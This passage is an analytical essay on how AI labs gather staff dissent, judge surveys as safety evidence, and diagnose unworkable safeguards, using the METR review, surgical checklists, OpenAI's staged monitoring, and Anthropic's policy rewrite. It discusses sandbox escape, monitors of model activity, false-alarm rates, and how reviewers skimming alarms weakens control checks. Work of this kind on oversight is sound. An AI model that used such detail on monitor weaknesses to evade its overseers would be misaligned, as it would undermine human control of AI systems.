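The second row is the most surprising, because disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. In one group that agreed, the members told each other whom they preferred, found it was the same person, and stopped without mentioning a single fact.

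That result is less secure than the others. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and an earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit, with 12% of groups in conflict choosing correctly, compared with 24% of those in agreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment didn't reliably produce the disagreements it was meant to. Their own groups with a supporter of the best candidate have a different weakness, which is that those supporters may have been better at judging candidates. The researchers couldn't make anyone prefer the best candidate, so they used students who happened to.

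Still, nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without such a supporter got the answer wrong, and every group with all the facts got it right. A lab should take the last row of the table at least as seriously as the others. Before a meeting about the sandbox, the head of safety could ask each engineer for the facts they know about it and circulate the combined list. This would help the decision more than an argument between people who each know only some of the facts. In a real safety decision, though, nobody can be sure the list is complete, and disagreement is one way to find out what is missing.

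### Appointing someone to object

A manager who wants disagreement but hears none may appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever she thinks of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, and the experimenters had scripted every message that seemed to come from the other members. All the participants favoured a low award. Some met no dissent, some read arguments for a high award from someone who believed in it, and others read the same arguments from someone playing devil's advocate. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced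 the real dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

The devil's advocate may have failed because nobody knew what she thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* with three versions of the role. The group didn't know the advocate's own view, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. After discussing a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. They produced more and better solutions after hearing a real dissenter than after hearing any of the three devil's advocates, even when they knew that the advocate agreed with the argument the experimenter had asked her to make.

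Nemeth measured thoughts and suggestions, which aren't the same as good decisions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) comes closer to real workplaces, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop these groups from looking mainly for information that supported what they already preferred. Earlier reviews, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite in the 2006 paper, found that devil's advocates also raise the quality of group decisions. Taken together, these results suggest that an appointed objector may be better than no objector and worse than a real one.

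For a lab, this means looking for someone who really doubts the measure before appointing a devil's advocate. If the head of safety finds such a person, she should introduce them as someone who thinks the sandbox check has a flaw, not as a devil's advocate. Anthropic asks its staff to criticise each Risk Report, and the wording of such a request could matter. Asking "What worries you about this report?" invites people to say what they believe, while asking them to "argue against this report" may produce minor objections that nobody holds and the report's writers can easily rebut.

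If nobody has any doubts, the lab can appoint someone to test the measure rather than argue against it. Nemeth is sceptical of red teams, groups that a company sets up to attack its own plans, because their members are also playing a part. Her criticism applies to red teams that only debate. A red team that gets a model out of the sandbox has shown that the sandbox can fail, whether or not its members expected to succeed.

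### Why engineers at AI labs may hold back

Engineers at AI labs have some additional reasons to stay silent. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider outside checks on whether a lab follows its own safety framework. They expect some employees to censor themselves during these checks because they fear retaliation, believe nothing will change, or worry about money and the law. They base this on studies of other fields and have no data from AI labs, so a lab can use their list to decide what to look for but not to estimate how common each reason is.

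Many engineers own shares in the lab they work for, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if her objection delayed a release and the share price fell by 1%. Her colleagues would lose money too, so they have a reason to discourage her. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect.

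Secrecy between teams silences even people who would be happy to talk. A lab has good reasons to limit who knows about an unreleased model or a security weakness. But a tester who saw the model run commands on the server may not be allowed to discuss it with the infrastructure engineer, and neither will know there is anything to discuss. The lab needs at least one person with access to both teams' work who asks each team what the other should know.

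Engineers may stay silent because a deadline makes objecting seem pointless. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complained in 2026 that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. If an engineer needs two weeks to confirm her suspicion about a test and the release is three days away, she can reasonably conclude that there is no point in raising it. She may plan to raise it during the next release cycle instead, but that schedule will be just as tight.

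Legal worries affect both staff and management. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not know what they can tell a reviewer. Managers may not want to ask because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, a review showing that the company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond properly could help establish negligence in court. One way to reduce that risk is to respond to the harms a review finds. Some lawyers will conclude instead that the company should write down as little as possible, but a lab that avoids asking still has the faulty sandbox.

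Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting, protection for people who report problems, and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover. They also suggest bonuses for complying with the framework and penalties for failing to. I doubt that these bonuses and penalties would reduce silence, because an engineer whose bonus depends on compliance has a new reason not to mention that her team skipped a test.

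Some lab employees voice their disagreement among colleagues. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Based on interviews with a dozen employees, the Irish Times also describes encrypted chats and private dinners where researchers from several companies discussed the risks of AI.

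This is Kassing's second route, dissent to colleagues, turning into the third. The report is limited evidence because it quotes only two messages from one chat and doesn't say how many people were in it. People who worry about AI are more likely to join such a group, so "all" may mean only all of the worried ones. The messages also don't show that executives were unaware. Six employees told the paper that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, and several researchers put their names to public warnings, so neither shares nor fear had silenced everyone.

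The report shows that opinions can circulate widely among staff without appearing in any official count. A lab shouldn't read staff chats to find these opinions, because staff would just move the conversation elsewhere. It could ask participants whether they would be willing to send management an anonymous summary of the two or three concerns that come up most often.

### Staff surveys as safety evidence

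Labs also ask their employees for opinions as part of safety assessments. In early 2026, Anthropic needed to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail.

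The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Eleven people chose the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five didn't. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

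However, one of the five never said so directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR thought the company should have reported that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also criticised the survey's design. Staff who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to tick the same box as those who saw no chance. They could read in the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which hints at the expected answer. After its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge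 how AI affects their work.

Contacting the five was reasonable, since people sometimes misread questions. But those who gave the reassuring answer could have misread the question too, and nobody checked whether they had.

Suppose a lab surveys 100 researchers, of whom 40 think a model can replace an entry-level colleague and 60 don't. One in ten of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box, so 42 people say yes, 36 correctly and 6 by mistake. If the lab follows up with everyone, it will find both kinds of mistake and arrive at the true figure of 40. If it follows up only with the people who said yes, it will correct those 6 but miss the 4 who wrongly said no. That leaves it with 36, which is further from the true figure than the original 42.

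This happens even if the follow-up is polite and nobody feels pressured, because questioning only the people who say yes can lower the number of yeses but never raise it. If a quarter of the 36 also back down when a colleague messages them to ask whether they are sure, the count falls to 27. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its five respondents hard, but it had read only summaries of those exchanges.

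Even if nobody questioned a result of zero yeses out of 16, the lab could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 17% of its researchers would answer yes. At a lab with 500 researchers, that could be 85 people. If a proportion *p* of all the researchers would answer yes, the chance that 16 picked at random would all answer no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which equals 5% when *p* is about 17%. To lower the limit from 17% to 5%, the lab would need 59 answers without a single yes, and to lower it to 1% it would need 299.

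If the lab counts the unclear answer as a yes, the limit rises to about 26%. Before the follow-up, five of the 16 people had declined to give the most reassuring answer, which is consistent with about 11% to 59% of researchers doing the same. These figures all assume that the lab picked the 16 at random. If they were volunteers, or people the safety team knew well, the calculation doesn't apply, and a larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't fix the problem.

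The 17% figure is a limit on how many staff would say the model can replace a researcher, not the chance that it can, and those staff could all be wrong. A survey is good evidence about what people believe, but it is evidence about the model only to the extent that they have used it enough to know. METR asked Anthropic to describe what kind of access the participants had and for how long.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It had run its own evaluations, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's conclusion doesn't extend to more capable models, such as Claude Mythos Preview. METR wrote its review under a trial arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR recommended neutral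 wording, more respondents, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to write in any percentage.

### How to ask

The head of safety should ask engineers for their views before she decides, while an objection can still change something, and tell them when she will decide. This counters the belief that speaking up is futile more directly than any assurance could. Asking about a decision she has already made teaches engineers not to speak up next time. If the sandbox check has to start on Monday, she can say so and ask now for problems to review at the end of the month.

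She should then ask each person privately and in writing before any meeting. Once a group knows that most of its members agree, the rest have a reason to keep quiet, and facts that only they know may never come up. Engineers are more likely to be frank with someone who doesn't decide their pay or promotion, so neither their team lead nor the team lead's boss should collect the answers. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management, so the lab could consider using an outsider. Even without names, if the results show that one person on a team of four distrusts the monitor, everybody will guess who it is. The lab can combine small teams when it reports the results and paraphrase comments that would identify their writers.

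The questions should make it easy to give an unwelcome answer. For the sandbox check, she might ask:

- What is the chance, as a percentage, that a model could get from this sandbox to the internet in the next three months?
- What have you seen that makes you think so? A hunch is fine.
- What does the check cost you, and have you or your colleagues found ways around it?
- Who would give a higher figure than you?

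The last question is useful because people often know about a colleague's doubts even when managers don't. Engineers have to be able to answer questions about workarounds safely, because if the lab disciplines the first one who admits to using a workaround, others won't mention theirs.

She should start with the people most exposed to the measure, including the engineers who submit sandbox requests every week, the reviewer who approves them, and whoever is on call when the monitor raises an alarm at night. Many will be junior, and they probably won't answer an open invitation, since 13 of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave inexperience or low rank as a reason for staying silent. If there are too many people to ask, she should pick names at random from a list of everyone who works under the measure rather than rely on volunteers or managers' suggestions.

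Some engineers won't answer the survey. They may be busy, content or afraid, and the head of safety can't tell which from the survey. If 60 of 100 engineers answer and six of them think the sandbox is unsafe, the true number among all 100 could be anywhere from six to 46. She can narrow that range by picking ten of the other 40 at random and having someone those engineers trust talk to them.

Finally, she should follow up all the answers in the same way. She should talk to everyone if she has time, or otherwise pick the same proportion of the reassured and the worried at random, and use the same script for every interview. Ideally the interviewer won't know what each person answered the first time. Engineers who said the sandbox was safe should have to explain what they took "safe" to mean, just like those who said it wasn't. The report should give the first and final answers, how many people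 changed their minds in each direction, and the reasons they gave.

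## When engineers say a safeguard is unworkable

An engineer will probably call a safeguard unworkable whether the lab has an adoption problem or a faulty measure, so the head of safety needs evidence that distinguishes the two. Four questions will usually produce some. Does the trouble fade once people have training and better tools? Do the objections come from new users or experienced ones? Does the safeguard work where people apply it fully? Do engineers mostly work around the same step?

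### Telling an adoption problem from a faulty measure

Training is the easiest thing to try. In the invented lab, the security team could teach engineers the new configuration format and give them a script that finds errors before they submit requests. If reviewers then send back far fewer requests and the wait drops from four days to one, the lab had an adoption problem. If engineers have mastered the format and still wait four days, something else is causing the delay. Fewer complaints may only mean that people have given up, so the head of safety should also count returned requests, hours of waiting and workarounds. Even a shorter wait may only mean that people have become quicker at a pointless task. She should train a randomly chosen half of the teams a month before the others, so that she can separate the effect of training from that of engineers getting used to the check.

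If most complaints come from people new to the check, they may need time to learn it. People who have used it for months are more likely to be objecting to the check itself. Experience with the check matters more here than seniority, since a new hire who has submitted forty requests knows it better than a director who has submitted two. Rates also matter more than totals. If 12 of 60 regular users complain and 8 of 16 newcomers do, most complaints come from regular users, but a newcomer is two and a half times as likely to complain. Either pattern can mislead, because experienced engineers may be defending old habits or may have stopped complaining because they have a workaround, and junior engineers often say nothing.

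To find out whether the check works when people apply it fully, the head of safety could slip ten unsafe configurations into the queue of the reviewer who follows it most carefully. If she follows the checklist exactly and still passes every sandbox that can reach the internet through its software server, the check is faulty and training won't help. If she catches all ten while other reviewers miss half, the lab probably has an adoption problem. But people who apply a check carefully tend to be careful about everything, so the check may contribute little to their good record. Applying it fully may also require something the lab can't provide, such as an uninterrupted hour for each request from someone who receives forty a day. A check that works only under those conditions may take more effort than it is worth.

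Workarounds show where a check gets in people's way. If 25 of 30 known workarounds avoid the same step, the lab should examine that step first. If they are spread across the whole check, engineers more likely don't understand the check or don't think it is worth their time. A cluster doesn't prove that the step is badly designed. The form for it may keep crashing, which the lab can fix without changing the rule. Or the step may be the one that stops people from doing something dangerous, in which case the lab should expect people to try to get around it. The lab also knows only about workarounds that leave a trace or that somebody admits to. Before removing an unpopular step, the head of safety should find out what got through when people skipped it.

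### What happened with the surgical checklist

Surgeons have had this argument about a checklist from the World Health Organization. Its 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the procedure, are meant to improve communication in the operating theatre and make care more consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison in 101 hospitals, after the provincial government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals.

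| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and nor was the overall fall in deaths in Norway.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. The eight hospitals may have improved because of the checklist, or because their staff had begun to pay more attention to safety. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over this question and notes that the hospitals improved even though teams didn't complete every item. If partial use was enough to cut deaths by almost half in those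 eight hospitals, poor adoption alone doesn't explain why so little changed in Ontario's 101.

Some defenders did blame poor adoption of the checklist. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted those figures, and his objection gave The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* its headline. His objection is reasonable, and the dates strengthen it. The compliance figures come from the first half of 2013, but the last patients in the main comparison had their operations by about early 2011, so even accurate figures wouldn't show what teams were doing two years earlier.

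Haynes and Atul Gawande raised two more objections in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a BMJ debate with Urbach and Justin Dimick. They thought three months was too soon to look for an effect, and that the Ontario figures included too many minor operations on outpatients, who rarely die. Urbach and colleagues' data largely answer the point about outpatients. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, much the same as for all patients. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals had also used an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce the checklist, though nobody knows how good the programmes were. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late.

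Although the change in Ontario was not statistically significant, the data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death with the checklist to a 3% rise. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but one as large as Haynes and colleagues found is not.

The Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues dealt with the problem of timing by introducing the checklist to surgical specialties in random order, so at any moment some were using it and others weren't. If surgery was getting safer everywhere, patients in both groups would have benefited. But the design can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the training and attention that came with it. Urbach and Dimick also criticised the researchers for excluding patients whose surgical teams hadn't used the checklist when they were supposed to, and for not blinding the people involved. The exclusion changes the question from whether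 introducing a checklist helps to whether patients do better when their team completes one.

By Urbach and Dimick's account, deaths at a Dutch hospital didn't fall significantly after it introduced a surgical safety checklist, yet patients whose checklists were complete had less than half the odds of dying. That difference doesn't show that the checklist works, because emergency patients are more likely to die anyway. In Ontario, before any checklist, 4.5% of them died, compared with 0.71% of all patients. If teams skip the checklist mainly when a patient is bleeding to death, patients with complete checklists will survive more often even if the checklist is useless. An AI lab could be misled in the same way if it compares carefully reviewed training runs with hurried ones.

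In *Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation*, Conley, Singer and colleagues (2011) used interviews at five hospitals in Washington State to study adoption of the checklist. Staff adopted it where leaders explained why it mattered and showed them how to use it. When leaders didn't do this, staff became frustrated and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though the hospital required it. Such interviews are good evidence of how a rollout fails, but they can't show whether a checklist saves lives when everyone uses it.

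Larger programmes since then have also had ambiguous results. Haynes and Gawande cite a 39% fall in surgical deaths in Scotland during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such fall among patients who didn't have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, and did not fall in the others. Urbach and Dimick reply that deaths across the state didn't change, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from those that can't. Haynes and Gawande accept that these studies may only identify the hospitals that were capable of improving, but argue that even those hospitals need a tool to do so.

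Researchers could settle more of this by comparing four groups of hospitals: one with the checklist and team training, one with only the checklist, one with only the training, and one with neither. If training alone did as well as training with the checklist, the checklist would add nothing. If only the hospitals with both improved, neither would work without the other. An AI lab can run this experiment more easily than a health service because it can count the planted faults each group of teams catches, rather than wait for data on patient deaths. Without a test like this, defenders of any failed safeguard can say that people didn't use it properly.

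### Security rules that people couldn't follow

Computer security has a longer record of users being right about a bad design. In the 1990s, security departments tended to see employees who wrote down passwords as careless. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), which drew on a questionnaire and 30 interviews, found that employees had too many passwords and had to change them too often to remember them. Rules meant to make each password stronger led people to write passwords down or choose weak ones that followed a pattern, which made the whole system less secure.

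Adams and Sasse also found an adoption problem. Security departments told employees very little about real threats, so employees formed their own ideas about what needed protecting. Better explanations would have helped with that, but they would not have enabled people to remember a dozen random strings that change every month. The study therefore shows both kinds of problem in one measure, with the workarounds clustered at the step where people had to remember too much.

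A rule can also fail because of the other rules around it. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed that employees will put up with only so much effort that benefits the organisation and not themselves, and that they start to cut corners once they reach that limit. A lab might have ten checks that each take an engineer six minutes a day. The owner of each check can honestly say that six minutes is very little, but together the checks take an hour of the engineer's day. She will probably drop whichever check is easiest to avoid, which may not be the least useful one.

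This means the lab should add up the time its checks take before it asks why people avoid any particular one. A shared budget also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If the security team shortens the expense-claim process and engineers start using the sandbox check again, little was wrong with the check or its rollout. The budget is a metaphor drawn from interviews, though, so the lab can't look up how many minutes an engineer has left.

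Cormac Herley (2009) went further in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, arguing that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. He calculated that if internet users spent a minute a day examining web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times more than all phishing losses. He also argued that nearly all the warnings people saw about websites' security certificates were false alarms. On those figures, teaching people to take the advice seriously would have made them worse off.

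The same calculation can come out differently at an AI lab. If the sandbox check uses 1,000 hours of engineers' time a year at $200 an hour, it costs $200,000. If it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster, it is worth $1 million and the lab should keep it. If it removes only a tenth of that chance, it is worth $100,000 and the lab should redesign it. Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but it does show what the two sides would have to disagree about. Herley's users also bore most of the losses themselves, whereas an engineer who skips a check on a dangerous model saves her own time and puts other people at risk. Her choice can be sensible for her and still bad for everybody else.

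Google acts on this kind of complaint continuously. Its Tricorder platform runs automated checks on programmers' code and shows them warnings while they review it. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) explain in *Tricorder* that each warning has a "Not useful" button, which programmers can also use to report what went wrong. The platform's team tracks how often programmers press the button for each check. If they press it for more than about 10% of a check's warnings, the check's author has to fix it or the team may switch it off. Because the team set this threshold in advance, programmers don't have to win an argument about the check, and its author can't dismiss their complaints as resistance to change.

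Labs could copy the button and the author's duty to repair the check, but they should not copy the 10% limit. A programmer can usually tell at once whether a warning about her code is useful, and a missed bug will often turn up later without having done much harm. A safety check is meant to catch rare events, so almost all of its alarms may be false even when the check is worth having.

### An example with false alarms

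In a hypothetical example, a check covers 10,000 jobs that AI agents carry out at a lab each day. On average, five are harmful. The check stops four of those and 100 harmless ones, and a staff member spends 15 minutes reviewing each stop.

The check is more accurate than it seems to the people who work with it. It lets through 99% of harmless jobs and catches 80% of harmful ones. But harmless jobs are two thousand times more common, so 96% of the jobs it stops are harmless, and under Tricorder's rule it would have been switched off in its first week.

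The lab could train reviewers to work faster, or add a second filter that rechecks each stopped job and releases those that seem safe. In this example, the filter removes 90% of the false stops but also 5% of the true ones.

| Version | Stops a day | Hours of review | Harmful jobs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 104 | 26 | 4 |
| Training cuts each review to 8 minutes | 104 | 14 | 4 |
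| Second filter | 14 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Second filter and training | 14 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Original check, half the stops unread | 104 | 13 | 2 |

Training saves 12 hours a day, but 96% of stops would still be false, and engineers would have just as many harmless jobs interrupted. Complaints would probably fall because of the time saved, so a manager might mistakenly decide that she had solved an adoption problem. The filter deals with the cause and saves almost twice as much time.

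The filter also lets through one more harmful job every five days, or about 73 a year. The lab should readily accept that if the harm is deleting somebody's test files. But 73 a year could be far too many if the jobs get onto the internet and attack another company, though the original check already missed one a day.

If staff read every stop, the original check is safer than the filter. It loses that advantage if they read fewer than 95% of its stops, and people who have seen 24 false alarms in a row may well start approving jobs without reading them. If they approve a random half of the stopped jobs this way, the original check catches two harmful jobs a day, while the filter catches nearly twice as many if staff read all of its stops. But reviewers might skim the filter's stops too, since about seven in ten would still be false. If they skipped half of the filter's stops, it would catch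 1.9 harmful jobs a day, slightly fewer than the original. The case for the filter therefore depends on staff reading more carefully when there is less to read. That is plausible, and the lab can test it by planting harmful jobs among the stops and counting how many the reviewers notice.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that uses stages in a similar way. Detectors that need little compute examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute and look at what the model did and how it reasoned. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless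 they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A false alarm that takes 40 minutes to explain stops a training run just as a real one does, so researchers' experience of the system will depend heavily on how many false alarms reach people. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that number. If an engineer found the pauses intolerable, the solution might be better logs and practice at reading alarms, or it might be redesigning the investigators. The number of false alarms would help show which is needed.

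OpenAI's overhead figure of about 20% applies only to the inference being monitored, and the overhead varies a good deal between workloads. Inference is the processing a model does to produce output, and a training run also uses compute to update the model. If inference makes up half of a run, monitoring adds about 10% to the whole run, so a compute allocation that used to cover eleven runs now covers ten. A team whose runs are nearly all inference would lose almost twice as much.

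The delays to research may matter more than the compute. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August 2026, many workloads involving Astra were still waiting to resume, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This kept the protection in place while engineers found safe ways to do the work, which is much better than lifting it for the teams that complain most. It was expensive, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives a dollar estimate only for the compute used to investigate the attack, $4 million to $15 million, and not for the safeguards.

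OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these changes to staff objections. It told reporters that the changes were part of a general tightening as models became more capable and not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### Cheaper classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic has reduced the burden of a safeguard by redesigning it. Its Constitutional Classifiers filter users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that the first published version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the next version had a refusal rate of 0.05% and needed about 1% more compute. That is roughly 500 wrongful refusals per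 million harmless requests, down from 3,800, although the company measured the two versions on different traffic.

Training users could not have achieved this, because a chemistry student whose homework question is refused hasn't misunderstood the filter. However, these figures don't measure whether the filters still stop dangerous requests, and a filter that refused nothing would score better on both.

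Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policy, says that customers complained about wrongful refusals and that staff had to deal with the complaints and with requests for exemptions. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist misuse. He doesn't say that engineers' objections led to the cheaper version.

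### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

An engineer can also call a whole safety framework unworkable. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says in its list of past changes that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) also admits in a log of its policy versions that it finished one round three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

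That is a believable fault in the measure, because a rule that requires frequent tests will tend to produce hurried ones. But with the change, a dangerous ability that appears just after one assessment could go unnoticed for twice as long, unless a large increase in training compute triggers another assessment sooner. To establish whether the change was worthwhile, Anthropic would have to show that the slower tests found things the faster ones missed.

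The February 2026 rewrite went much further. It dropped Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Under that promise, the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade governments or other companies of the danger. Politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible.

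Karnofsky puts more weight on faults in the policy itself. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and led the work on the new version, so here a source does attribute a change partly to an employee's objections. But he was not a typical engineer, since the policy was his main job and he advised the executive in charge of it. Other employees seem to have doubted his solution, as he reports a good deal of internal discussion about whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments.

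His best argument is that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, perhaps for years, so they had an enormous incentive to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But the incentive would exist even if everybody followed the policy honestly, so it is a fault in the measure, not an adoption problem. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable try to meet its letter and forget its purpose.

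Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had addressed the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. The threshold may have stopped being useful, but the change also looks like a company abandoning a rule just before it would have applied. The policy rewrite had been under way for a year, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

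"Unworkable" can also mean either impossible or unwise in this argument. RAND claims that nobody can yet achieve the strongest security. Anthropic could have paused at any time, but Karnofsky objects that pausing alone would be a bad idea, since less careful companies would carry on and might gain from it. He may be right, but this is a judgement about competitors and acceptable risk, which no engineer can test in the way she can test a filter. A promise to pause was also supposed to require a sacrifice, so showing that the sacrifice would be large doesn't show that the promise was badly designed.

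In their outside assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any protection it already had, but did weaken its commitments about the future. One of these, on security against theft by states, is now only a recommendation for the industry. The old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't matching them, so the promise was never as firm as many people believed. But Anthropic then started from strong protections and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and adds more if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

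Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, mostly because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, but worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

The charge that Anthropic weakened a hard rule is therefore accurate. The company's diagnosis of the pressure on its assessors also seems right, but dropping the promise to pause wasn't the only remedy. If the problem is that the people who decide whether to pause would suffer from a pause, the company could have kept the rule and let someone else apply it. Karnofsky says that suitable outside reviewers are hard to find and that the company has little experience of using them, which is a reason to introduce outside review slowly. Anthropic's new policy does require outside review in some circumstances,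 but it no longer includes the promise to pause, which was the rule that most needed an independent judge.

### Keeping the protection while changing the safeguard

Every redesign in this section made something easier for somebody. People notice that immediately, but they may not notice for years if a redesign also weakened protection. Before a lab changes a safeguard, it should write down, in testable terms, what the safeguard protects against and how well.

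For the invented check on agents' jobs, the statement might be that it stops four out of five harmful jobs. The second filter stops only 3.8 out of five, so the lab has to make a decision it could otherwise have overlooked. Someone with the authority to accept risk can approve the loss, or engineers can try to recover it, perhaps by using some of the 22 hours the filter saves each day for a stricter first check. The lab should also record what the check achieves in practice. If reviewers are reading only half the stops, the true starting point is two out of five, and the filter may be an improvement.

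Every redesign should be compared with the original statement. Ten redesigns that each lose 5% of the catches will reduce four catches a day to 2.4, though each will look harmless beside the previous version. Anthropic has set a fixed baseline for its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Under its policy, the details can change, but Anthropic promises that the protections will stay at least as strong, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. To keep that promise, the company has to keep testing new versions against the old one, and it has to use new attacks, since matching the old version against attacks from 2025 would show little about how a new version would handle those of 2027.

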